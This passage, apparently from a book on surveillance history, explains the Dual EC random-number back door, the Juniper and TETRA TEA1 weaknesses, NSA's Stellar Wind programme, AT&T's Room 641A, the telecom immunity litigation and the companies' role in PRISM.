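The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, so the attacker only has to rebuild sQ from the output. As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC*, she tries all 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits. About half match a point on the curve. She multiplies each of these points by d, calculates what the generator would produce next, and keeps the candidate that agrees with the actual next output.

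The toy curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with remainders after division by 17, shows the steps. If Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, then P = 3Q = (10, 6). When the state is 2, the generator calculates 2Q = (6, 3) and outputs 6. Its next state is 16, because 2P = (16, 13). An eavesdropper who knows d and sees the 6 puts it into the equation and finds that y is 3 or 14, either of which works. She multiplies (6, 3) by 3 and gets (16, 13), which gives her the new state, 16, without learning the previous one. She can then predict that the next output is 10.

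This breaks encryption because software makes some of its random numbers public. When a browser opens a secure web page, the server sends it a random value that anyone on the line can read, and often uses the same generator to make the secret key for the connection. An attacker can use the public value to work out the generator's internal state and then compute the key, even years later from a recording of the connection.

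A suitable d exists for any P and Q on the standard's curve, but an honest designer would not know it. The points look the same either way, so no test of the generator can show whether anyone knows d.

### Warnings from 2004 to 2007

John Kelsey, one of the two NIST employees named as the standard's authors, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson of the security company Entrust, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. An attacker needs that private key. Johnson added that NSA had rejected another way of generating Q that would have made the private key much harder for the designers to know, and had not allowed him to discuss it in public. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

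Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, researchers at the Canadian company Certicom, described the attack in a patent application in January 2005. They wanted to patent methods for both using the back door and avoiding it. The patent office referred the application to the Defense Department, which advised against a secrecy order, and the text became public in July 2006. Hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

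In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, explained the attack in a short conference talk. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the generator in the standard. Users could in principle choose their own points, but NIST recommended against it and certified only products that used the published ones. Many products need that certification before federal agencies will buy them.

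NIST had also revised Dual EC that March. Some software mixes extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request, and in the 2006 version this often defeated the attack. The revision added a step that made the attack work again if the attacker could guess the extra data. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done that without restoring the back door. This is consistent with a deliberate plan, but also with poor design by people who had not thought about the back door.

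### The leaked documents and the RSA contract

The evidence about intent came from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, based on these documents, that the NSA had written the standard and apparently engineered the weakness. The documents also described a $250 million-a-year programme to influence the design of commercial products.

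Dual EC was the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit from the American company RSA Security that other firms built into their products, though most cryptographers had assumed that nobody used it. In December Reuters reported in Menn's *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (2013) that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. The payment was more than a third of the $27.5 million that RSA's developer tools had earned in 2005. According to iTnews' version of the report, *RSA paid $10m by NSA for encryption backdoor*, business managers had handled the deal, and many of the company's best engineers had already left. Several current and former employees said that officials had presented Dual EC as an advance and had hidden what they knew about breaking it.

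RSA (2013) denied signing a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew to be flawed, or any contract meant to weaken its products. It said it chose Dual EC in 2004, when the industry trusted NSA, and relied on NIST after the 2007 warning. The statement did not mention the $10 million. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, thought RSA was probably telling the truth about what it knew when it signed, but noted that relying on NIST did not explain why Dual EC stayed the default for six more years. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, later said the default had helped the company meet government certification requirements. But NIST had also approved three other generators, and had not recommended any of the four as a default.

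RSA's managers knew they were dealing with NSA but may not have known about the flaw. A company can therefore know who its partner is and still not understand what it is selling. At Crypto AG, engineers found flaws without knowing about the agencies' involvement.

NSA has said little. Richard George, a former technical director there, claimed in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so slow. That account is hard to believe if Reuters was right that NSA paid to put the generator into a product sold to many other companies.

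NIST advised against using Dual EC as soon as the news broke. It then removed Dual EC from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the loss of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and made the removal final in June 2015.

### How easily an attacker could use it

Shumow and Ferguson assumed that the attacker sees a full block of output, but real software may reveal less. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested the attack on four software libraries that encrypt web traffic. They did not know the real d, so they generated their own, put a matching Q into each library, recorded connections and tried to decrypt them. This required reconstructing parts of the program for three of the libraries.

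All the attacks worked. These are the longest times they took on a cluster of 16 processors:

| Library | What the attacker has | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | One connection | 0.04 |
| BSAFE for Java | One connection | 64 |
| Microsoft SChannel | Earlier connections too | 63 |
| Microsoft SChannel | One connection | 183 |
| OpenSSL, repaired | Most of the extra data | 0.02 |
| OpenSSL, repaired | Some of the extra data | 83 |

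The attack times differ mainly because of small design choices. BSAFE for C revealed a whole block of 30 bytes, but the Java version revealed only 28, so the attacker had to try 2³² candidates instead of 2¹⁶. OpenSSL mixed in the time, a counter and a process number, which the attacker also had to guess. OpenSSL's version of Dual EC also had a bug that stopped it from running, and the researchers had to fix that bug before attacking it.

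In 2008 an NSA employee, Margaret Salter, and a consultant, Eric Rescorla, proposed an extension called Extended Random, which makes each side of a connection send more random data. The Defense Department had asked for it, and Bernstein and colleagues found no convincing security reason for the change. The extension would have cut the work of the Java attack by a factor of about 65,000. The Java library contained code for Extended Random, but the extension was switched off in the copy that Checkoway and colleagues examined.

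Few public websites seem to have been exposed. The researchers scanned the internet and got usable replies from 21.8 million servers, of which only 720 showed the distinguishing mark of BSAFE for Java. About 2.7 million appeared to run SChannel, but Windows used Dual EC only if somebody selected it. The scan could not find every BSAFE server, and it covered only web servers, so it excluded Juniper's routers, which used Dual EC by default.

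### How an intruder took over Juniper's routers

Companies and government agencies used Juniper's NetScreen devices to run virtual private networks (encrypted links across the internet). On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the devices' software, ScreenOS, that could let an attacker decrypt this traffic. Researchers around the world started comparing versions of the software, and within five days Cryptography Engineering's *On the Juniper backdoor* (2015) had linked the problem to Dual EC.

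*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructed the history from dozens of versions of ScreenOS. As far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers had added Dual EC in October 2008, using the company's own value for the parameter Q. Juniper said in 2013 that this was safe, partly because ScreenOS passed the output through a second generator. That safeguard never worked in the normal configuration. The second generator ran in a loop that stopped once a counter passed 31, but the Dual EC routine used the same counter and left it at 32. The loop therefore never started, and ScreenOS used raw Dual EC output.

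The same release lengthened the public random value in each connection from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes, so the old length would have protected the traffic. The release also began generating these values in advance, usually before the secret keys. As a result, an attacker often needed to record only one connection.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. Before that, decrypting the traffic required the d for Juniper's point, which perhaps nobody knew. For more than three years afterwards, anyone who knew the d for the intruder's point could decrypt it. The devices' output looked as random as before, so neither customers nor Juniper could have detected the change by testing the output.

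To confirm the attack, the researchers bought a NetScreen device and installed software that used their own Q. They set up three kinds of private network on it and decrypted a connection to each, using only that connection's traffic. With one older protocol, the attacker must also guess a shared password, which is easy if the password is weak.

Juniper's first repair restored its original Q, and the company promised to remove Dual EC only after the press reported the researchers' results. A laboratory had certified ScreenOS for government use without noticing that the second generator never ran. Several experienced researchers also missed the bug, even though they expected one in that routine. AI models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026 and may make such bugs easier to catch.

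NSA's term for its own exclusive access is "nobody but us". The Juniper intruder changed a few constants, which locked out the previous holder of the key, if there was one, and let in a new holder. Critics of back doors usually warn that someone may steal the key, but this intruder did not need to. Without the earlier design, the intruder would have had to rewrite much more of the program and run a greater risk of discovery. A company that builds in a weakness for one agency therefore also has to protect its source code from everyone else, and Juniper, which sold security equipment to the federal government, failed to do so.

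The software does not show why Juniper chose Dual EC or how it generated its first Q. One release introduced several changes that helped an attacker, which looks deliberate, but a careless rewrite could have produced the same code. Checkoway and colleagues write that Juniper would not explain, even when Congress held a hearing. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) traced the attacks to Chinese hackers and reported a role for the Pentagon, which no one could have learned from the software alone.

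### TEA1, an 80-bit key with 32 bits of strength

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces and operators of critical infrastructure use in more than 100 countries, according to Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023). The European standards body ETSI introduced it in 1995 with four encryption algorithms. Only manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see them, as Zetter explains in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. Three Dutch researchers, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, reconstructed algorithms from the system and published their analysis in *All cops are broadcasting* (2023). They showed that one of the algorithms, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting.

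An eavesdropper who tries every key therefore has 2³² possibilities to test, or about 4.3 billion, instead of 2⁸⁰. At a billion keys a second, this takes about four seconds, while a full 80-bit search would take about 38 million years.

Unlike the Dual EC attack, this one requires no secret number, so anyone who learned how the algorithm worked could use it. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) adds that TETRA does not authenticate individual transmissions, so an attacker with access to a network could also send false messages.

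ETSI (2023) did not dispute the weakness in TEA1 but denied that it was a back door. It said it had specified the algorithms with national security agencies and that export controls determined their strength. Bokslag replied in Dark Reading that TEA1 used 80-bit keys like the other algorithms and that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had advertised it as weaker. He also gave little weight to ETSI's statement that it knew of no attacks, because listening to radio traffic leaves no trace.

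Here the designer has admitted intending to limit the encryption's strength, and the dispute is about what buyers knew. Some governments knew more than the radios' users. Hackaday quotes a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, about a sale of Italian TETRA equipment to Iran, in which the encryption was described as "less than 40-bits". A police force told only the key length of its TEA1 radios would have had no reason to suspect that the encryption was this weak.

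In October 2023 ETSI's technical committee agreed to publish all the TETRA encryption algorithms, as ETSI (2023) announced the following month. By then the Dutch researchers had released their reconstruction of TEA1 and two of the others.

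## What a technician's documents and the lawsuits show about telephone companies after 2001

Researchers could buy a router or a police radio and take it apart, but nobody outside AT&T could inspect the rooms where its cables met those of other internet companies. The public learned about the help telephone companies gave NSA after September 2001 from officials who talked to reporters, a technician who kept some wiring documents, and lawsuits.

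Two internal reports later supplied much of the rest. Congress ordered the first in 2008 from the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence director's office (2009). The New York Times sued for it and received a version with many deletions in April 2015. The second is a draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), leaked by Edward Snowden. It came out in June 2013, according to the ACLU's *Draft NSA IG Report* (2013). The declassified report gives the better account of disputes inside the government. The leaked draft describes what each company did but identifies the companies only as Company A to Company G.

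### What Bush authorised in October 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush signed an order that let the NSA collect communications inside the United States without the FISA court's approval. The programme, code-named Stellar Wind, covered the content of telephone calls and internet messages, and their metadata, meaning records of who contacted whom and when.

NSA could collect content if its own staff found probable cause to believe that one party was involved in terrorism or, at first, was in Afghanistan. The first order could also have covered calls between two people in the United States. NSA's director, Michael Hayden, said he noticed this only when David Addington, the vice president's lawyer and the drafter of the order, pointed it out. Hayden told Addington that NSA would not collect such calls. By January 2007, the agency had targeted about 37,664 selectors for content,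 8 percent of them American.

NSA collected metadata in bulk for a method called contact chaining. An analyst starts with a suspect's telephone number, lists every number it has been in contact with, and then lists the contacts of each of those. If every number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, two steps would reach 1,640 numbers. Analysts can't know in advance whose records they will need for the second step, so NSA wanted all of them. In 2006 it estimated that its analysts would see about one in every four million telephone records in the database.

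The chains produced leads for the FBI, mostly American telephone numbers. Agents often closed these leads after a database check or an interview showed no link to terrorism. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*, intelligence officials struggled to name specific ways the programme had thwarted attacks, and its secrecy made it less useful. Hayden thought "the real gold of the Program" was messages between foreigners that only passed through the United States. NSA already had authority to intercept such telephone calls, but the order gave it access to cables that carried them together with Americans' traffic.

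### 147 letters to the companies

Between the attacks and Bush's order, Companies A and B contacted NSA and asked how they could help. Company B had noticed odd patterns in its domestic calling records and offered NSA the records, but NSA had no authority to accept them and suggested the FBI instead. After the order, NSA officials approached both companies and Company C and told them that taking part was voluntary, and all three agreed. Together they could reach about 81 percent of calls between the United States and other countries. Company A alone could reach 39 percent. It was probably AT&T, then the largest American long-distance carrier.

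As in 1945, the companies seem to have started before they had anything in writing. The draft dates the first telephone calls they supplied under the programme to 6 and 7 October, and Hayden's first letters to 16 October. But it also says that NSA officials began approaching the companies only on 8 October, so some of these dates may be wrong. The three companies were already supplying calls under older authorities, which could explain the inconsistency.

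Hayden's letters said that the president had authorised the help under Article II of the Constitution, which makes him commander in chief, and that the attorney general agreed it was legal. NSA sent new letters each time Bush renewed the order, usually every 30 to 60 days. By December 2006 five companies had received 147 letters.

FISA provided for a written certification from the attorney general, which would have protected the companies better. The draft mentions no such certification before 24 January 2006, more than five weeks after the press revealed the programme. Until then the companies relied mainly on assurances from NSA's director, who had never read the Justice Department's legal opinion. When NSA's general counsel asked for the opinion, Addington refused to provide it but read him a few paragraphs over the telephone.

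Some companies wanted more legal assurance. In June 2003 Company C asked for a written opinion from the attorney general and an order to comply. Two months later he wrote to the company that the request was lawful and directed it to comply. Company F, an internet provider, also asked for a letter from the attorney general. Its chief executive reportedly agreed to help, but the company stayed out because it feared lawsuits. When Company G wanted to consult an outside lawyer, NSA stopped pursuing the company because it judged that the company's help was not worth telling another person about the program.

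### Who knew

By January 2007 the NSA had cleared 3,033 people to know about Stellar Wind, including 60 in Congress and 14 at the FISA court. Most of those overseeing the program learned of it late. Hayden briefed the four leaders of the intelligence committees on 25 October 2001, and later said that no member of Congress had ever suggested stopping the program. The FISA court's presiding judge learned of it in January 2002, and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, was told that May. She could read a legal summary at the White House but not keep it. The court's other judges did not learn of the program until January 2006.

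NSA's inspector general was not briefed on the programme for ten months. The agency's general counsel said the president would not allow it. Until John Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003, he was the only lawyer in its office that advises the president on the law who knew about the programme. Even his direct superior did not know. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. He did not mention that FISA allows warrantless surveillance for 15 days after Congress declares war, a provision that makes little sense if the act stops applying in wartime. The inspectors general reported that the Justice Department's watchdog found this reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate".

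### The hospital visit of March 2004

Yoo's successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, concluded that his memoranda did not accurately describe what NSA was doing and therefore could not justify it. Most of the details are redacted from the declassified report, but the NSA Office of the Inspector General explains the dispute. The lawyers accepted three of the four kinds of collection but found that the law prohibited the fourth, the bulk collection of internet metadata. NSA had assumed that it did not "acquire" a communication until someone selected it from the collected data.

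Attorney General John Ashcroft agreed with their concerns on 4 March 2004 and fell seriously ill the same day. His deputy, James Comey, took over his powers and would not certify the next renewal, which was due on 11 March. On the evening of 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the order for him to sign. Comey had hurried there first. Ashcroft repeated his objections and said that Comey was now the attorney general.

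Bush renewed the order the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller considered resigning. After meeting Comey and Mueller, Bush agreed on 19 March to end the disputed collection, and NSA stopped it a week later. In July Kollar-Kotelly signed an order that restored essentially the same power, with limits on which data links NSA could use and how many people could see the results.

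NSA's letters to the companies on 12 March said the counsel to the president had approved the programme, whereas earlier letters had named the attorney general. The draft doesn't mention any company asking about the change. Once government lawyers were allowed to read the file, they did more to restrain the programme than the companies did.

### The splitter at 611 Folsom Street

In January 2003 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, toured the company's switching centre at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco and saw workers building Room 641A beside the equipment that routed telephone calls. Wolfson recounts in *The NSA, AT&T, and the Secrets of Room 641A* that ordinary technicians could not enter the room and that the NSA interviewed people before they could work there. AT&T transferred Klein to the building that October. He discovered that fibres from the room tapped into the circuits of WorldNet,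 AT&T's internet service, and he kept copies of the installation documents.

Internet traffic travels through glass fibres as pulses of light. An optical splitter divides the light between two fibres, each carrying every pulse at reduced strength. One fibre takes the traffic to its destination, and the other delivers a complete copy somewhere else. Receivers tolerate some loss of power, so customers notice nothing. The splitter copies everything in the original fibre and cannot pick out one suspect's messages.

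AT&T had put the splitters on its peering links, where it exchanges traffic with other internet companies, so the copies included messages from those companies' customers to people on AT&T's network. The copies went to Room 641A, which held a Narus STA 6400, a system that analyses large volumes of traffic as it passes. A diagram in *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility* shows the room connected to a secret government network. The document is from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued AT&T.

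EFF asked J. Scott Marcus, who had advised the Federal Communications Commission on internet technology and had held a top secret clearance, to interpret the evidence. According to LinuxSecurity's *The Newbie's Guide to Detecting the NSA*, he worked from Klein's observations and 120 pages of AT&T manuals. He concluded that the equipment was suited to large-scale surveillance and that its designers had not tried to place the splitters where they would avoid domestic traffic. He estimated that AT&T had 15 to 20 such sites, which together could copy about a tenth of purely domestic US internet traffic.

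The documents prove that AT&T installed the splitters and sent the copies to the room. AT&T did not deny that they were genuine and tried to keep them sealed as trade secrets. The evidence of the NSA's involvement is Klein's account of the agency's visits and of who could enter the room. He also heard of similar installations in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego, but he had not seen them. Marcus's estimates of the number of sites and the share of traffic are inferences. Klein understood the wiring much better than the programme behind it, and his explanation of the room's purpose is also an inference. His statement in CorpWatch's *US: AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence* links the room to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project whose funding Congress had cut in 2003.

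Experts later narrowed some of the gaps. Reid (2018), in *Brian Reid Declaration*, found it hard to imagine that the plaintiffs' communications had never passed through the splitters in 17 years. In a declaration included in EFF's *Appellants' Excerpts of Record* (2019), the computer scientist Matthew Blaze pointed out that officials describe filters that remove purely domestic messages, which would be unnecessary if the tapped links carried none. Another expert, Ashkan Soltani, added that large email providers constantly copy mailboxes between data centres in different countries, so a message between two Americans can cross a border without either of them knowing.

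None of these experts had seen what happened inside the room, and a system can copy all the traffic but keep very little of it. The leaked draft supports that reading. According to the draft, NSA sent its selectors for internet content directly to equipment at "company-controlled locations", and the equipment sent back the results. That arrangement closely matches Room 641A, although the draft does not mention the room.

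### How the newspapers got the story

Two New York Times reporters, James Risen and Eric Lichtenblau, learned of the warrantless eavesdropping in 2004. Officials told the paper that publication would harm national security, and its editors held the story for about a year. They ran it on 16 December 2005, shortly before Risen was due to publish a book that included it. Because of the delay, voters in the 2004 presidential election did not know about a programme over which the head of the FBI had nearly resigned. The next day, Bush confirmed that the government intercepted international messages but did not mention bulk metadata.

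The article persuaded Klein to come forward. He wrote his statement on 31 December and took his documents to EFF on 20 January 2006. He also approached the Los Angeles Times, which worked on the story and then dropped it. Klein blamed government pressure. The editor, Dean Baquet, said the paper could not work out what the documents showed, which is plausible given how much experts had to infer from them. Other publications ran the story in April.

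On 11 May USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA the call records of tens of millions of Americans. Verizon and BellSouth denied it, and in June the paper withdrew its claim about them. It stood by its report on AT&T. Five members of the congressional intelligence committees said officials had confirmed that part to them. The Federal Communications Commission declined to investigate because the government had claimed the state secrets privilege in a related lawsuit.

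Later documents support the story's main claim. According to the leaked draft, Companies A and B supplied call records in bulk, and Company C supplied selected records for a few months. Verizon's denial did not cover the past conduct of MCI, a large long-distance carrier it had bought that January, so the denial could have been accurate even if MCI was one of these companies. According to a declassified letter in EFF's court record, the FISA court ordered AT&T, Verizon, Verizon Wireless and Sprint to hand over call records in 2010.

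By then the companies were acting under compulsion. NSA's general counsel said that after the Times article, one provider no longer wanted to supply records on the president's authority alone and preferred a court order. The court issued the first order on 24 May 2006. It gave NSA essentially the same records as before, so the change protected the company more than its customers.

### Qwest's refusal

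Qwest, a telephone company in the western United States, said publicly that it had not taken part. In May 2006, a lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said that officials had asked for customers' records in autumn 2001. According to the lawyer, Nacchio learned that they had no warrant and refused until he left in June 2002.

By then, prosecutors had charged Nacchio with insider trading, for selling shares when he knew that Qwest would probably miss its financial targets. A jury convicted him in April 2007. In court papers that became public that October, he claimed that NSA had made an improper request at a meeting on 27 February 2001, before the attacks, and had punished Qwest's refusal by withholding contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If that was true, he might honestly have expected Qwest to do better than it did. Prosecutors rejected this account. The jury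 never heard the classified evidence he wanted to use, and no court found that NSA had retaliated.

The NSA Office of the Inspector General's draft report gives a different account of Company E. In early 2002, NSA asked the company for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. Its chief executive agreed on 11 February. Talks continued into 2003, when its general counsel decided against helping. Company E was probably Qwest, the main local telephone company in Utah. If so, Qwest did refuse, but Nacchio had first agreed, and the general counsel made the final decision after he had left. The draft's account begins in September 2001, so it cannot show what happened in February 2001.

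### Hepting v. AT&T and the immunity law

EFF sued AT&T on behalf of its customers on 31 January 2006, in *Hepting v. AT&T*. One of the laws it relied on entitles each customer to at least $1,000 if a company unlawfully gives away records, so ten million customers could have claimed $10 billion. More than 40 similar suits against telephone companies followed, according to *Congress and the Court* (Olsen, 2009).

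The government intervened and asked the judge, Vaughn Walker, to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. He refused in the summer of 2006, reasoning that the general subject was hardly secret because the government and AT&T had already said so much about it in public. He also held that no reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed that the mass surveillance EFF alleged was legal. An appeals court heard arguments in August 2007 but had not ruled when Congress changed the law in July 2008.

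The new law required a judge to dismiss a suit against a company if the attorney general certified that the company had not given the alleged help, or had given it under a court order, a directive or a proper written certification. The attorney general could also certify that the company had helped with a counterterrorism programme that the president authorised between September 2001 and January 2007, after receiving written requests that called the programme authorised and "determined to be lawful". The judge could review the evidence privately but could reject the certification only if substantial evidence did not support it. If the attorney general said that disclosure would harm national security, the judge could not reveal which ground applied, so the dismissal would not show whether the company had helped.

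The wording fitted NSA's letters closely. It left open who had to have determined that the programme was lawful, so it covered even the letters of March 2004, when the acting attorney general had refused to certify the programme. The attorney general filed his certification in September 2008, and Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of other suits in June 2009.

EFF appealed, arguing that Congress had given the executive branch too much freedom to keep constitutional claims out of court. Olsen's article examines the immunity law in light of *United States v. Klein*, an 1872 decision (unrelated to Mark Klein) in which the Supreme Court stopped Congress from dictating the outcome of pending cases. The appeals court upheld the immunity law on 29 December 2011. It found that Congress had set a standard for courts to apply and that people could still sue the government. The Supreme Court declined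 to hear the case in October 2012, according to EFF.

### Did the companies deserve immunity?

Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith. In the weeks after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, senior officials told them in writing that the president had ordered the programme and that the attorney general considered it lawful. The companies could not check this because the legal opinions were secret. They could not defend themselves in court either, because only the government could waive the state secrets privilege. The Senate intelligence committee warned in 2007 that companies facing huge lawsuits might refuse lawful requests in future.

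Opponents replied that Congress had decided in 1978 which documents protect a carrier, and that a letter from NSA's director was not one of them. AT&T had handled government wiretaps for decades and had experienced lawyers. Companies C and F saw the problem and asked for more than the letter.

The argument that the companies acted in good faith is persuasive for October 2001 but much less so for later years, when the emergency had passed and they kept receiving the letters. It also does not explain why the lawsuits had to end. Senator Arlen Specter proposed making the government the defendant instead of the companies, so that the courts could still decide whether the programme was legal and the government would pay any damages. The Senate rejected his proposal in February 2008.

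Suits against the government also produced rulings on the wiretapping, so critics slightly overstated the point when they called the suits against the companies the only chance of an open court test. A judge in Detroit held in August 2006 that the warrantless eavesdropping was unconstitutional, but an appeals court threw the case out because the plaintiffs could not prove that NSA had intercepted their communications. In 2010 Walker ruled for an Islamic charity and two of its lawyers whom the government had wiretapped without a warrant. An appeals court reversed that ruling because the government had not consented to such suits for damages. *Hepting* was better placed than these cases on both issues, because the plaintiffs had documents from inside the company and the defendant did not share the government's immunity.

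The appeals court recommended a suit against the government, which EFF had already filed in September 2008 as *Jewel v. NSA*, again relying on Klein's evidence. In 2015 the judge, Jeffrey White, wrote that Klein could only speculate about what happened in Room 641A because he had never worked inside it. White gave final judgment for the government in April 2019. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in June 2022. The customers had lost their case against the company because they could sue the government instead, but that suit failed because they could not prove what happened in the company's room. No court decided whether the copying at Folsom Street was lawful.

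### AT&T's "extreme willingness to help"

In August 2015 The New York Times and ProPublica published NSA documents from Snowden's files about FAIRVIEW, a programme that had begun in 1985. The documents do not name NSA's partner, but the reporters identified it as AT&T from several clues. One was that a FAIRVIEW cable damaged by the 2011 Japanese earthquake returned to service on the same day as a cable AT&T operated. Former intelligence officials confirmed the identification.

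NSA staff praised AT&T's "extreme willingness to help". The company had installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its US internet hubs, far more than Verizon had. This suggests that Marcus's estimate of 15 to 20 sites was about right. AT&T's engineers were often the first to try new collection technology. In 2011 the company began supplying 1.1 billion domestic mobile-phone records a day, after a push to start before the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. In one document, NSA employees were reminded to be polite when visiting AT&T's buildings because the relationship was a partnership, not a contract.

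AT&T answered that it did not voluntarily give information to investigators except when a life was in danger. By 2011 court orders and directives covered much of what it supplied, so its answer could be true even if the company was also eager to help.

AT&T's partnership with NSA, called FAIRVIEW, had a large budget, whereas the telegraph companies said they had worked for nothing. NSA spent $188.9 million on FAIRVIEW in 2011, about twice as much as on its next-largest corporate programme. Stellar Wind had cost far less, about $146 million over five years, including money for partnerships with companies. The published figures do not show how much of either sum reached AT&T, or whether the company made a profit after paying for equipment and staff.

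## What leaked slides and official reviews show about PRISM

AT&T let the NSA copy traffic as it passed along cables. On 6 June 2013 The Washington Post and The Guardian revealed that the NSA also obtained messages from the internet companies that stored them, under a programme called PRISM. Their source was a 41-slide presentation from Edward Snowden, which the NSA had prepared that April for its own analysts. According to the slides, PRISM cost about $20 million a year and covered nine companies:

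| Company | Collection began |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 September 2007 |
| Yahoo | 12 March 2008 |
| Google | 14 January 2009 |
| Facebook | 3 June 2009 |
| PalTalk | 7 December 2009 |
| YouTube | 24 September 2010 |
| Skype | 6 February 2011 |
| AOL | 31 March 2011 |
| Apple | October 2012 |

All nine dates fall after August 2007, when Congress passed the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702. The timing is consistent with companies acting under legal orders, but the first reports suggested something closer to a partnership.

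### "Directly from the servers"

The Post first reported that the NSA and the FBI were tapping directly into the companies' central servers, and that the companies took part knowingly. The companies denied it within hours. Apple said it had never heard of PRISM. The chief executives of Google and Facebook, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg, each wrote that their company had not joined any programme that gave the government direct access to its servers.

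About a day later the Post dropped its claim that the companies had knowingly participated. It added that, according to another classified report, the NSA sent its instructions to equipment at "company-controlled locations", not to the companies' own servers. But the same phrase appears in the leaked draft of the inspector general's report on Stellar Wind, in a description of collection with the help of telephone companies, so the Post may have introduced a new mistake when it corrected the first.

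The confusion came from a slide that advised analysts to use both traffic on cables and collection "directly from the servers" of the nine companies. To an analyst who already knew the procedure, the quoted phrase meant only that the messages came from the company that held the account. Outsiders reasonably took it to mean that the NSA could search the servers whenever it liked.

The companies' denials were also narrow. PRISM was the government's internal name, so a company could comply for years without hearing it. The companies' lawyers knew about the collection, even if they did not know the code name. The New York Times reported that several companies had negotiated with officials over how to deliver data, and that Google and Facebook had discussed building secure portals to do so. Twitter had declined to make delivery easier. In March 2014 the NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, testified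 that the companies had known of the collection and that the law had compelled them to help.

### How a request reached a company

The slides and later official reports show how a request moves through PRISM. Suppose an NSA analyst wants the emails of an arms broker in Istanbul who uses an American email service.

1. The analyst enters the broker's address in the NSA's targeting software. She records why she believes he is a foreigner abroad and what foreign intelligence his messages are likely to contain.
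2. Two senior NSA analysts review the request. No judge sees the address.
3. If the NSA also wants messages already in the account, an FBI unit checks for signs that an American uses it.
4. Another FBI office, the Data Intercept Technology Unit, sends the address to the company, which has already received a directive.
5. The company delivers the messages to that office, which forwards them to the NSA. With some services, the NSA can learn at once that the broker has logged in or sent a message.
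6. The NSA's systems sort what arrives into databases, such as PINWALE for text, NUCLEON for voice and MARINA for internet metadata. The CIA and the FBI receive copies from some accounts.

The company sees the address but not the analyst's reasons for choosing it, so its lawyers cannot judge whether the broker is a suitable target. A company can object to a clerical error, but for any other objection it has to challenge the directive itself.

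### Yahoo's secret challenge

In November 2007, Yahoo received directives under the Protect America Act and refused to obey them, arguing that they violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The act expired in February 2008 while the case was pending, but the FISA court held that directives issued earlier still bound the company. On 25 April, Judge Reggie Walton ordered Yahoo to comply.

Yahoo asked to wait until it had appealed, and Walton refused. The government then proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day that would double every week. After n weeks the total would have been:

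$1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1)

That would have come to $1.75 million after one week, about $26 million after four and about $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly Yahoo's revenue for all of 2008. Yahoo began handing over data in May. The date on the NSA's slide, 12 March, is before Walton's order, so the dates in the list may not all mark the first delivery.

In August 2008 the court that reviews FISA court decisions ruled against Yahoo. It accepted that a company could defend its customers' rights, but held that the government needed no warrant for this kind of foreign intelligence surveillance and that the government's safeguards made the searches reasonable. The judges relied partly on the government's assurance that it kept no database of information collected incidentally about Americans who were not targets. But the agencies kept Americans' messages collected along with foreigners' and later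 searched them by name, so the judges may have thought this safeguard was stronger than it was.

In January 2009 the court published a censored opinion that did not name Yahoo. The Post later reported that the ruling helped officials persuade other companies that the courts had approved such demands. The leaked slides date the start of collection from Google to five months after the ruling. Yahoo had challenged the executive branch without exposing government secrets, as Deeks hopes companies will, but its customers did not learn of the challenge until 2013. In 2014 the government agreed to release about 1,500 pages of the case file.

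### The search of Yahoo's incoming mail

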